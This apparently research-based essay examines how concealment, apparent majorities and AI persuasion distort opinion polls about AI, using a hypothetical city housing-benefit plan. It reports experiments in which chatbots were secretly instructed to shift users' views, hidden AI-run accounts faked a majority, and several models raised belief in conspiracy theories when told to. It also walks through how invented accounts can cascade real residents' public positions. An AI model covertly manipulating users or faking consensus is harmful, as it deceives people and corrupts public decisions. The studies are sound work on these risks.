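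People who depend on such decisions also view them differently from everyone else. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to allocate social benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people. Non-recipients consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The payment gave them a reason to think about the question and answer honestly, so the error was probably a real misjudgement. In the city, a homeowner might support the plan partly because he wrongly believes that claimants are happy with it.

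Many people asked about these systems have never heard of them. A 2025 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 93% were aware of driverless cars but only 18% were aware that AI is used in welfare benefits (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). When a poll asks the other 82% for an opinion on that use, they may base their answer only on the description in the question.

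People who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. In early 2026, Annenberg asked people how AI was likely to affect government services. Among those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 36% expected a positive effect and 24% a negative one. Among those who had not used it, the figures were 12% and 40%. Experience may have reassured the users, or people who already liked AI may have been more likely to use it.

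### Acceptance of AI in less democratic countries

People in less democratic countries say they accept AI more readily. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries that Nicole Gillespie and colleagues ran between November 2024 and January 2025. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. Their model has the form

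A = α + βD + controls + error,

where A is a country's average acceptance of AI, D is its democracy score, and β is the difference in acceptance associated with one extra point of democracy. They then did the same for how trustworthy people thought AI was and for how far they trusted it. The table gives β for each outcome.

| Outcome | No controls | Controls for population and income | Controls for AI literacy | Both sets |
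|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

Every coefficient is negative, but the controls remove most of the relationship. With both sets of controls, a country five points higher on the index scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7, and the result for trust is no longer statistically significant. The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

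The enthusiasm may be real. Many of the less democratic countries in the survey are emerging economies, where people may see more to gain from AI. Kiss and Rosa-García found that adding the democracy score reduced the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%, which would attribute most of the gap to other causes.

They favour explanations in which living under a less democratic government changes what people think. People who are used to unexplained official decisions may ask for fewer explanations from a computer. People may also have learned to defer to authority, or have come to defend the institutions they live under and so tolerate AI as well. In each case their survey answers would be sincere, so a list experiment would not reveal any hidden opposition.

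Kiss and Rosa-García do not discuss concealment, but a small amount of it could produce their result. Their fully controlled estimate for acceptance implies a difference of 0.23 points between countries five points apart on the index. If 12% of people in the less democratic country raised their answer by two points out of caution, that would create a difference of 0.24 points. List experiments on support for authoritarian regimes have found an average gap of 14 points, so 12% is plausible, although a question about AI in general is much less dangerous than one about the president. Kiss and Rosa-García also cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries, which found more positive attitudes to AI in flawed democracies than in full ones. Few Europeans in either group would expect punishment for disliking AI, so fear probably isn't the whole explanation.

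The survey panels may also differ, since an online panel in a poorer country may over-represent people who are young, urban and comfortable with technology. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge this problem. Controlling for average age and education cannot remove it if people who join panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and education. People in some countries may also tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. This would raise both their self-rated AI skills and their reported acceptance of AI, which might be one reason the literacy controls fit the data so well.

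Country averages of direct answers cannot separate these explanations, because each predicts higher acceptance where democracy is weaker. More controls cannot settle the matter either, because the full model already has 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, and none measures what people would say in private. Researchers could at least test for concealment by putting indirect questions with placebo lists to comparable samples in several countries at each end of the index.

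### Missing information about China's social credit system

Experiments that change what people know can distinguish some of these explanations. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao ran such an experiment in China for a 2022 article in *The Journal of Politics*. *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, published by the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, summarises the article.

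China's social credit system rewards people for trustworthy behaviour and penalises them for breaking rules. By 2018, 43 Chinese cities had pilot schemes, with penalties that could include losing access to trains, loans or government jobs. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters. Opinion surveys found that almost 80% of citizens supported the system. Most of the local schemes shared data between agencies and made little use of advanced algorithms, so this result is evidence of support for digital surveillance more than for AI.

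In 2019 Xu, Kostka and Cao surveyed 750 students at three elite universities. They randomly assigned each student to read about the system's role in keeping order, its use for political repression, both, or neither. The example of keeping order was the punishment of a drunk driver who had caused an accident, and the example of repression was the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government.

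Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered support by 12%, which is about 0.9 points if the percentage is relative to that average. Reading about order did not raise it.

Students' stated support for the system fell after they read about a critic who was punished, so at least some of them had not known or considered how the system could be used and were willing to say that they now liked it less. If they had all known about the repression and praised the system to protect themselves, this reminder of the danger should have kept their stated support high or raised it. The effect was also larger among students who got their information only from state media, who would have had the most to learn.

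State media had given the students little chance to find out. Xu, Kostka and Cao read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state outlets and found that 2.8% were negative. Only one of those reports mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence. This coverage may also explain why the message about order had no effect, since the students had probably heard it many times. Favourable messages can change opinions when they are newer to people. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

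The Chinese experiment measured a change in stated support, so it doesn't rule out concealment. Some students may have overstated their support both with and without the message. If the message frightened others into giving a safer answer, the true fall in support was larger than 12%. Elite students may also react differently from the rest of the population.

In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, those who knew about social credit through state media supported it more. The researchers did not assign anyone to follow state media, so people who already trusted the government may have been more likely to both follow its news and support its policies. People with little trust in their fellow citizens also liked the system more because they thought it would make others behave better, which suggests that some support was sincere.

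After the students read one short example of the system's worst use, repression, their average support was about 6.6 out of 10. At least among these students, informed support was thus lower than the headline figure but still considerable.

### Pressure to hide AI use or to display it

People may be less frank about using AI than about whether they approve of it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 students about their own and their peers' use of AI, and the students reported less use for themselves than for their peers. Questions about peers can indirectly measure students' own use, because someone embarrassed by her own behaviour may still describe it accurately when she attributes it to her classmates.

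The gap could also appear if every student told the truth about themselves. At a university where 70% of students use AI and all of them admit it, the gap would be 20 points if the average student guessed that 90% do. The figures would be the same if 90% used AI, everyone guessed correctly, and 20% of all students hid their use. Students could easily guess too high because they notice only the classmates who use a chatbot. Such errors can be persistent: in the benefits surveys, people misjudged claimants' trust in AI even when they were paid to be accurate.

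List experiments avoid this problem because they don't ask anyone to guess about other people. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used one with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, and estimated that almost three times as many students had cheated with chatbots as admitted it directly. Artificial deflation would have made that gap smaller, though careless answers could account for part of it. The list and direct figures nearly matched in the survey of paid online participants, and this contrast suggests that concealment depends on what people stand to lose, as students who admit to cheating may fear expulsion.

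Employees also hide their use of AI from their employers. In Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey, which Kiss and Rosa-García used, 57% of employees said they had done so and had presented AI's work as their own. They admitted this to researchers, so workers who deceive their managers do not necessarily deceive pollsters. An employer's own staff survey would be less reliable, because managers might see the answers.

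Employees can also face the opposite pressure, to appear to support AI. If a company promotes people who embrace AI, someone who finds it useless may praise it in meetings and use it for show. Her use would add to the usage figures, but neither they nor a staff survey would reveal her opinion. Even without such pressure, frequent users may have doubts. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI daily said they were worried about it.

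There appears to be no published list experiment on whether the public supports a particular AI deployment, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments on language models rather than people, to look for attitudes that do not appear in their answers to direct questions. The size of any sensitivity bias in polls about AI is therefore unknown. It is probably small in a national poll about the pace of development. It could be larger among benefit claimants and others who have someone to fear, but a national sample usually includes too few of them for their caution to noticeably affect the results.

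## How an apparent majority changes what people say and think

A claimant may hide her view of the housing-benefit plan because she fears the benefits office. She may also fear her neighbours' disapproval, and that risk depends on how many of them seem to disagree with her. The *apparent majority* is the share of people who seem to an observer to hold a view. If this impression is wrong but people adjust what they say to fit it, their answers can make it look right.

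### Kuran's model

The economist Timur Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he presented a mathematical model of how people decide what to say in public. He used the same idea in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain the sudden fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

In the model, a person weighs her reputation against her integrity. Taking a side brings her more friends and fewer enemies if many others are on that side, but saying something she does not believe makes her uncomfortable. She ignores how the policy would affect her, because one person among thousands will not decide whether it goes ahead.

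Let x be a resident's private opinion of the city's plan, from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and let S be the share of people she expects to support it publicly. Then

value of opposing = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

value of supporting = F(S) + N(x),

where f and F are the social rewards of joining each side and N is the satisfaction of being honest. All three increase with the number in brackets. In the simplest version, each function just equals that number, and the resident switches sides when S reaches 1 − x. A mild opponent with an x of 0.4 will publicly support the plan once 60% of people seem to. A firmer opponent with an x of 0.2 holds out until 80%. If the mild opponent is a claimant who thinks supporters get paid sooner, and this is worth an extra 0.2 to her, she switches at 50%.

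The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) calls this switching point a person's *threshold*. Two people with the same private opinion can have different thresholds because one has more to lose.

### Ten residents and five invented ones

Suppose ten residents discuss the plan on a neighbourhood website. Four support it and say so, while the other six privately oppose it. Five of those six will publicly support the plan if apparent support gets high enough. One needs to see 50%, two need 60%, one needs 70% and one needs 80%. The sixth will never support it. Apparent support starts at 40%, so nobody switches. Then the contractor who wants to sell the system adds five invented supporters to the discussion.

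| Stage | Visible supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invented accounts | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Five invented supporters join | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Opponents with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 60% switch | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Opponents with thresholds of 70% and 80% switch | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| The invented accounts disappear | 9 of 10 | 90% |

Nine of the ten real residents now publicly support the plan, though only four support it privately. If the council checks everyone's identity at this point, it will find no invented respondents and still report 90% support, because identity checks can remove fake votes but can't undo their effect on real people.

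The contractor needed only three of the five accounts. With three, the visible share starts at 7 of 13, or 54%, which is enough to move the first opponent. That raises the share to 62%, and the other four then switch in turn. With only two accounts, the share starts at 50%. The first opponent still switches, which raises the share to 58%, but no one else does. The third account therefore wins over four more residents.

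Public support among these ten people can settle at 40%, 50% or 90% without any change in their private opinions, so a pollster cannot infer from one of these figures what people privately think. The example assumes that residents notice every account and believe it is real. Someone who suspected that the new accounts were fake would discount them. A small change in the thresholds could also stop the cascade. If the first opponent's threshold were 55% instead of 50%, three invented accounts would not change anyone's public position.

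### Pluralistic ignorance and sudden collapse

Each of the five residents who switched can see that almost everyone supports the plan, but can't see that four of the other supporters are also pretending. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people in a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. Kuran traces the term to Richard Schanck's 1932 study of a community, and the idea to Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 of an "impression of universality".

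Such agreement can last for years, because each person who pretends to agree makes the majority look real to the others. It can also end very quickly. If a newspaper published a secret ballot of the ten residents showing 40% support, the apparent majority would fall below all five thresholds, and all five residents could go back to opposing the plan openly. Opponents could get the same result dishonestly by inventing five people who oppose the plan. Visible support would fall from 90% to 60%, and the residents with thresholds of 70% and 80% would stop supporting the plan. That would leave 7 supporters out of 15, or 47%, and the other three would then stop too.

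Kuran's historical cases show how badly observers can misread public agreement. In September 1977, a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the protests. Some governments seem to have understood the value of keeping people ignorant of each other's views. Communist Czechoslovakia polled its citizens but warned researchers in its official bulletin that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

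*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation. With some refinements, the simulation produced the pattern he described, in which cascades are rare but spread through most of the population when they happen. Their likelihood depended on how much people knew about others' views.

The theory explains a collapse afterwards much better than it predicts one. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people. A sudden swing is also weak evidence that the earlier agreement was insincere. If support for the city's plan fell from 90% to 40% in the week that the system wrongly refused 300 claims, many former supporters would have changed their minds because they had learned something new about the system.

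The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in his New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He doubted that private preferences are always the "true" ones. A racist who is ashamed of his racism may express in public what he thinks is right on reflection. In the city, a homeowner may privately like the plan because it would lower his taxes, but oppose it publicly because he thinks it unfair to claimants. A secret questionnaire that recorded him as a supporter would have measured what he wants for himself, which may differ from what he would agree to as a citizen.

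### How private opinion can follow

Private opinions never changed in the ten-person example, and Kuran's 1989 model also treats them as fixed. In his 1995 book, Kuran argued that public pressure can eventually change them. People find it distressing to hold a belief that everyone around them seems to reject, so some give it up. People who grow up later may never think of the arguments that nobody dared to make in public. If the five residents who switched came to believe what they were saying, their preference falsification would become sincere conformity.

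Surveys that ask people why they hold a view are a poor way to detect the influence of an apparent majority. In several Russian polls in the 2000s, 12% to 17% of respondents said they supported Putin partly because people around them respected him, but others may have been unaware of this influence or unwilling to admit it. Asking people to guess how popular he is does not help much either, because they tend to project their own views. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues' 2022 working paper *Endogenous Popularity* reports that in 2018 his opponents most often guessed that 30% to 40% of Russians supported him, while his supporters guessed about 65%.

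### Changing Putin's apparent majority

Researchers can get around this problem by changing the apparent majority themselves. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, did so in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, when about two-thirds of Russians told pollsters that they supported Putin. That was a clear majority but well below the 80% or more seen in the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as high or low. One randomly chosen group read that a strong and stable majority supported Putin. Another read that only two-thirds did, the lowest level in recent years. A third group read neither description. All three groups then said whether they supported him.

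| Survey | Support with no description | Change when described as low | Change when described as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, national, face to face | 63% | −8 points | −2 |
| June 2021, national, online | 52% | −6 | +1 |
| August 2021, regional, online | 56% | −11 | 0 |
| September 2021, national, face to face | 67% | −7 | −2 |
| August 2021, list experiment in the regional survey | 56% | −12 | −5 |

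Describing Putin's ratings as low reduced his support in every survey, though the June 2021 result was significant only at the 10% level. Describing them as high had no statistically significant effect in any survey.

Stated support for Putin could fall for two reasons after people heard that he was losing popularity. People who had always opposed him might feel safer admitting it, or supporters might think less of him. Buckley and colleagues separated these cases by following the description of his falling popularity with a list experiment on support for world leaders. Longtime opponents would never have counted Putin among the leaders they supported, so their new frankness would lower support as measured by a direct question but not the list estimate. Former supporters would stop counting him, which would lower both.

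The calculation subtracts one list experiment's estimate of Putin's support from another's. Among people who read no description, the study's results imply an average of 1.00 leaders supported on the short list and 1.56 on the long list, which adds Putin, so his estimated support was 56 percent. Among those who read that his ratings were low, the averages were about 1.01 and 1.45, so his estimated support was 44 percent. This 12-point fall is close to the 11-point fall in direct answers, and Buckley and colleagues conclude that people had sincerely changed their minds.

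Artificial deflation should largely cancel out here, as it may have in the comparison of Putin's support before and after the invasion of Ukraine. The list and direct figures were also both 56% among people who read no description, so there was little sign of deflation, although opposite errors might have offset each other.

Noise is a bigger problem, even with more than 14,000 people in the list experiment. The 95% interval for the fall in support is about 4 to 20 points. If the true fall was near 4 points, most of the 11-point fall in direct answers came from people who had stopped pretending. The experiment is good evidence that some of the change was sincere, but it cannot show that all of it was.

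It's also unclear why people changed their minds. Both descriptions gave the same figure, so people weren't responding to the number itself. Some may have wanted to agree with the majority, while others may have taken a falling rating as evidence that Putin was governing badly. Buckley and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They suggest that the favourable description had no effect because many Russians already believed it. This does not fit the evidence they cite very well, since only about 42% of Russians in December 2021 thought that a majority supported the president. The description should have been news to many of the others. They also suggest that people pay more attention to bad news. Either way, the city's council should not assume that announcing 62% support will win over more residents. A local paper that reported "only 62%, down from 75%"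 might change the next poll more.

### Videos during a Chinese consultation

In September 2023, the Chinese government held a public consultation on changes to a security law, including penalties for clothing or speech that harmed "national sentiments". About 100,000 people commented, compared with a median of 322 for such consultations. Short videos about the proposal spread widely on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many used very similar language, which led to speculation about a common source, though there is no direct evidence of one.

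In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed some of these videos to people while the consultation was open. The 2,122 participants watched a one-minute video supporting the law, one criticising it, one of each, or no video. Participants could then write a comment, which the researchers promised to submit anonymously to the government's website.

Among people who watched no videos, 11.4% wrote a critical comment and 5.6% wrote a supportive one. Videos supporting the law reduced critical comments by 4.8 percentage points and increased supportive ones by 4.0. Critical videos increased critical comments by 6.6 points but did not affect supportive ones. People who saw one video from each side commented much like those who saw none.

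These effects would be enough to reverse the result of a consultation that counted comments. Without a video, 67% of the comments that took a side were critical, compared with about 41% after a supportive video. The first figure may be higher than in an ordinary consultation, because participants also read examples of officials abusing their power and of public comments changing a law. But all groups read these examples, so they do not explain the difference.

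The videos might have changed what people thought of the law, or what they thought others would think of its critics. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how unpatriotic they considered anyone who proposed amendments and how unpatriotic they thought others would consider such a person. Their own views averaged about 5.1, and their guesses about others averaged about 5.6. This gap resembles mild pluralistic ignorance, though the two scales had different labels and are not strictly comparable. Supportive videos tended to raise both ratings.

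In a follow-up, 536 new people watched a supportive video, either a calm one or an emotional one that disparaged critics. They then learned that earlier participants had rated critics at 5.14 on average, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. So they knew how tolerant other people were, but not how many had commented or on which side. The emotional video had discouraged criticism more than the calm one in the main experiment, but there was almost no difference between the two in the follow-up.

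Fisman and colleagues conclude that the videos worked largely by changing beliefs about other people. The follow-up offers only modest support for this. It had no group that watched nothing, so it could show only whether the gap between the two videos had shrunk. For critical comments, the estimate was so imprecise that the gap may not have shrunk at all. The evidence is better for supportive comments, where the change between the two experiments was statistically significant.

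Fear of the government is another possible explanation. In a list experiment with 312 people, the researchers found no significant sign that participants expected the government to punish critics, and they could rule out that more than 20% did. But the supportive videos had reduced critical comments by less than 5 points, so fear in even one person in ten could have mattered.

Whatever the cause, the effect was no longer detectable among the 333 participants who gave valid answers when the researchers contacted them again after 6 and 12 months. Fewer than one in five remembered what the videos had said. A temporary effect can still matter if it coincides with the consultation. Fisman and colleagues searched Douyin and another video platform for the 50 most relevant popular videos and found that supportive ones had received almost 90% of the views.

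### Comments and secretly controlled accounts

A few comments can suggest what other people think. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, advertised posts by an American racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. The posts carried no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each, all written by real users. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by roughly 45% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect.

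In a companion experiment with about 5,000 online participants, opposing comments made people think less of the organisation and cut their donations to it by 7.5%. The comments that drew the most reactions also reduced support, so an official who measured approval by counting reactions would have drawn the wrong conclusion. As in the Russian surveys, the unfavourable signal had more effect than the favourable one.

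Donati and Song cannot say how much of this came from the comments' arguments and how much from the impression that others disagreed. An experiment on climate change described in PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* supports the second explanation. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told PsyPost that people's attitudes had moved towards what they took to be the majority view among commenters. But every comment thread was unanimous, so the experiment does not show how many dissenters would eliminate the effect.

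A 2026 article in *Science* warns that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could fake a majority. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, tested what secretly controlled accounts could achieve, using posts that people had written in advance. They built a private social network and paid 311 Americans to use it for at least half an hour a day over three days, mostly to discuss transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine. In one version, six secret accounts made 100 posts with right-wing talking points. In another, the posts were left-wing, and a third version had no secret accounts. Each network had more than 2,000 posts, so the planted ones made up less than 5%.

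On a scale from 0 to 100, people on the network with right-wing accounts ended up 1.3 points further right than those on the network without secret accounts. They also came to see the American public as further right relative to themselves. The left-wing accounts had no reliable effect on either measure.

If the accounts had changed opinions by changing the apparent majority, people whose perception of public opinion shifted most should also have changed their own beliefs most. Alister and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. This counts against the idea that perceived majorities explain the change, although measurement error can easily hide a correlation between such small shifts. The shift to the right is itself uncertain, because each version ran only once, in a different week, with everyone on a network talking to each other. A few forceful participants could have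 produced a difference of 1.3 points without the secret accounts.

### When the majority consists of AI systems

Several AI systems in one conversation can also form a majority by themselves, even if everyone knows they are AI. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that people were more likely to change their opinions in a discussion with several AI agents than with one, and felt more pressure to conform. The agents' arguments might explain part of this, because a chatbot can persuade someone on its own.

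*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used questions with correct answers, such as estimating people's income. Participants relied on a panel of AI advisers more when its members agreed. The paper attributes this partly to ordinary pooling of advice and partly to conformity, since adding more advisers did not steadily improve people's decisions. Earlier research on social issues suggested that people were unlikely to treat agreement among AI systems as a sign that the systems were right. The two results are compatible if people trust a panel of computers to estimate an income but not to judge whether a benefits system is fair.

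An AI-run account can also make people better informed. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added a bot with accurate beliefs to networks of human participants, who could choose whom to follow. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and their beliefs tended to become more accurate, though people who were already open to correction may have been more likely to follow it. Afterwards, 51% of participants on these networks said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% on networks without one, so many had apparently recognised it. The researchers conclude that this suspicion did not undermine the bot's influence. If the same is true in the city, labelling AI-run accounts would satisfy the disclosure condition but might do little to weaken their effect on residents' opinions.

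## Experiments on how AI systems change their users' opinions

The tenant who came to support the housing-benefit plan after months of using a secretly instructed chatbot is invented. Whether real chatbots could distort a poll in this way depends on whether they can change users' opinions when instructed to, and whether they do so in ordinary use. For polls about AI, it also matters whether they change opinions about AI. Researchers have run very large experiments on deliberate persuasion, but only a few on ordinary use and almost none on opinions about AI.

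### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the participants' average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

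A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, moved people 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, but telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. A month after chats with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

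Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on voters. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chats increased support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially preferred the other candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

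*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that opposition voters moved by up to 10 points in further experiments in Canada and Poland, which had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively, according to Scientific American. The effect exceeded 10 points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably settled their opinion of Trump long before the experiment, but fewer voters would have had a firm view on psychedelics. A plan to change how a city handles housing benefit is more like the ballot measure in this respect.

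An average shift in points doesn't show how many people changed sides, which is what the city's poll would count. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI system. If all 380 opponents in the city's poll had such a conversation and switched at the same rate, about 182 of them would become supporters. Support would rise from 62% to 80% if no supporters changed their minds. This is close to a worst case. Some people who switched may have had no settled view, and might have answered differently the second time even without a conversation.

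### AI compared with expert human persuaders

The 2026 study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance, to give the human persuaders a good chance.

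| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

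In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A contractor who wanted the city to approve the plan would therefore do best to run a chatbot campaign just before the poll. A second poll the following year would avoid most of the effect, unless the campaign was still running.

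### True and false arguments

There is only weak evidence that chatbots are better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, as they would be if people could recognise false claims. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, however, since telling another model to invent evidence did not significantly increase its effect.

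Participants in the 2026 study were poor at detecting errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) more directly compared how well AI persuades people of true and false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Most of the theories were false. The experiments had no control group because, in earlier experiments of this kind, people who chatted about something unrelated had barely changed their beliefs.

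A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version, which kept those safeguards, had about the same effects. Participants thought the chatbot that argued for the theory made stronger arguments and gave more new information than the one that argued against it, and they considered it no more biased.

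The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one hardly changed, at 11.0. The instruction worked partly because the chatbot sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts that supported a false conclusion. An auditor who checked each sentence of the city chatbot's answers might find no errors, even if the answers as a whole gave a false picture of the plan.

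The effect also depends on developers' choices. When the researchers told newer models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

These results also show that a change of opinion can be an improvement. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing accurate evidence is better informed, and getting that evidence from a machine doesn't make the new opinion less genuine. If the city's chatbot corrected a rumour that the AI system would read tenants' private messages, support might rise by several points, and the council could reasonably count the new supporters. Even participants whom the chatbot had misled usually recovered when a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, they were 5.8 points less convinced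 of the theory after the correction than they had been at the start.

### Changed beliefs and public statements

In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would publish it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. The three models that promoted conspiracy theories increased belief in the theory, but they raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and each increase could have been due to chance.

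A council that judged opinion from online posts could therefore miss a change that a confidential poll would detect. This differs from preference falsification, because someone who keeps quiet about a new belief she is unsure of has not claimed to believe the opposite.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. So petitions may also mislead, because an AI campaign could increase the number of signatures without a matching change in what people think of the cause.

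### From paid participants to everyday users

Most people in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a responsive AI. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven. In the 2026 study, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers excluded people who failed an engagement test, nobody interrupted to argue the other side, and participants gave their opinion again as soon as they had finished. In the American election experiment, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release about the study in *Nature*. Outside an experiment, a tenant who asks a city chatbot about his boiler will probably read two sentences and leave.

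*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes much closer to the tenant's situation. Its researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform they had built. For eight weeks, some people used an ordinary chatbot, while the others used one secretly instructed to argue against their existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. At the end, some users of the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

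Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was small because the subject rarely came up.

These numbers can be translated into poll results if opinions of the city's plan follow a normal curve. With support at 62%, a shift of d standard deviations gives

new support = Φ(0.305 + d),

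where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z, and Φ(0.305) is 62%. The covert effect would raise support from 62% to 63.3%, and the open conversation would raise it to about 75%. An increase of 1.3 points is well within the poll's margin of error and wouldn't change its meaning. In a referendum that stood at 49.5% it would be enough to change the result.

The effect could be larger in the city than in the experiment. Tenants would ask the council's chatbot about rent and benefits, which would give it more natural openings to mention the plan than a general chatbot gets from questions about recipes and computer code. But tenants might be more suspicious of anything that comes from the council.

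### What repeated exposure could add

A single session also can't show what happens when someone uses a chatbot every day for years. Suppose that each persuasive conversation moves a person by e points and that a share r of any accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations the total shift approaches

e / (1 − r).

If each monthly conversation shifted a user's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect survived each month, the total shift would approach 16.7 points. It would stay there for as long as the conversations continued, instead of fading as it did in the follow-up surveys.

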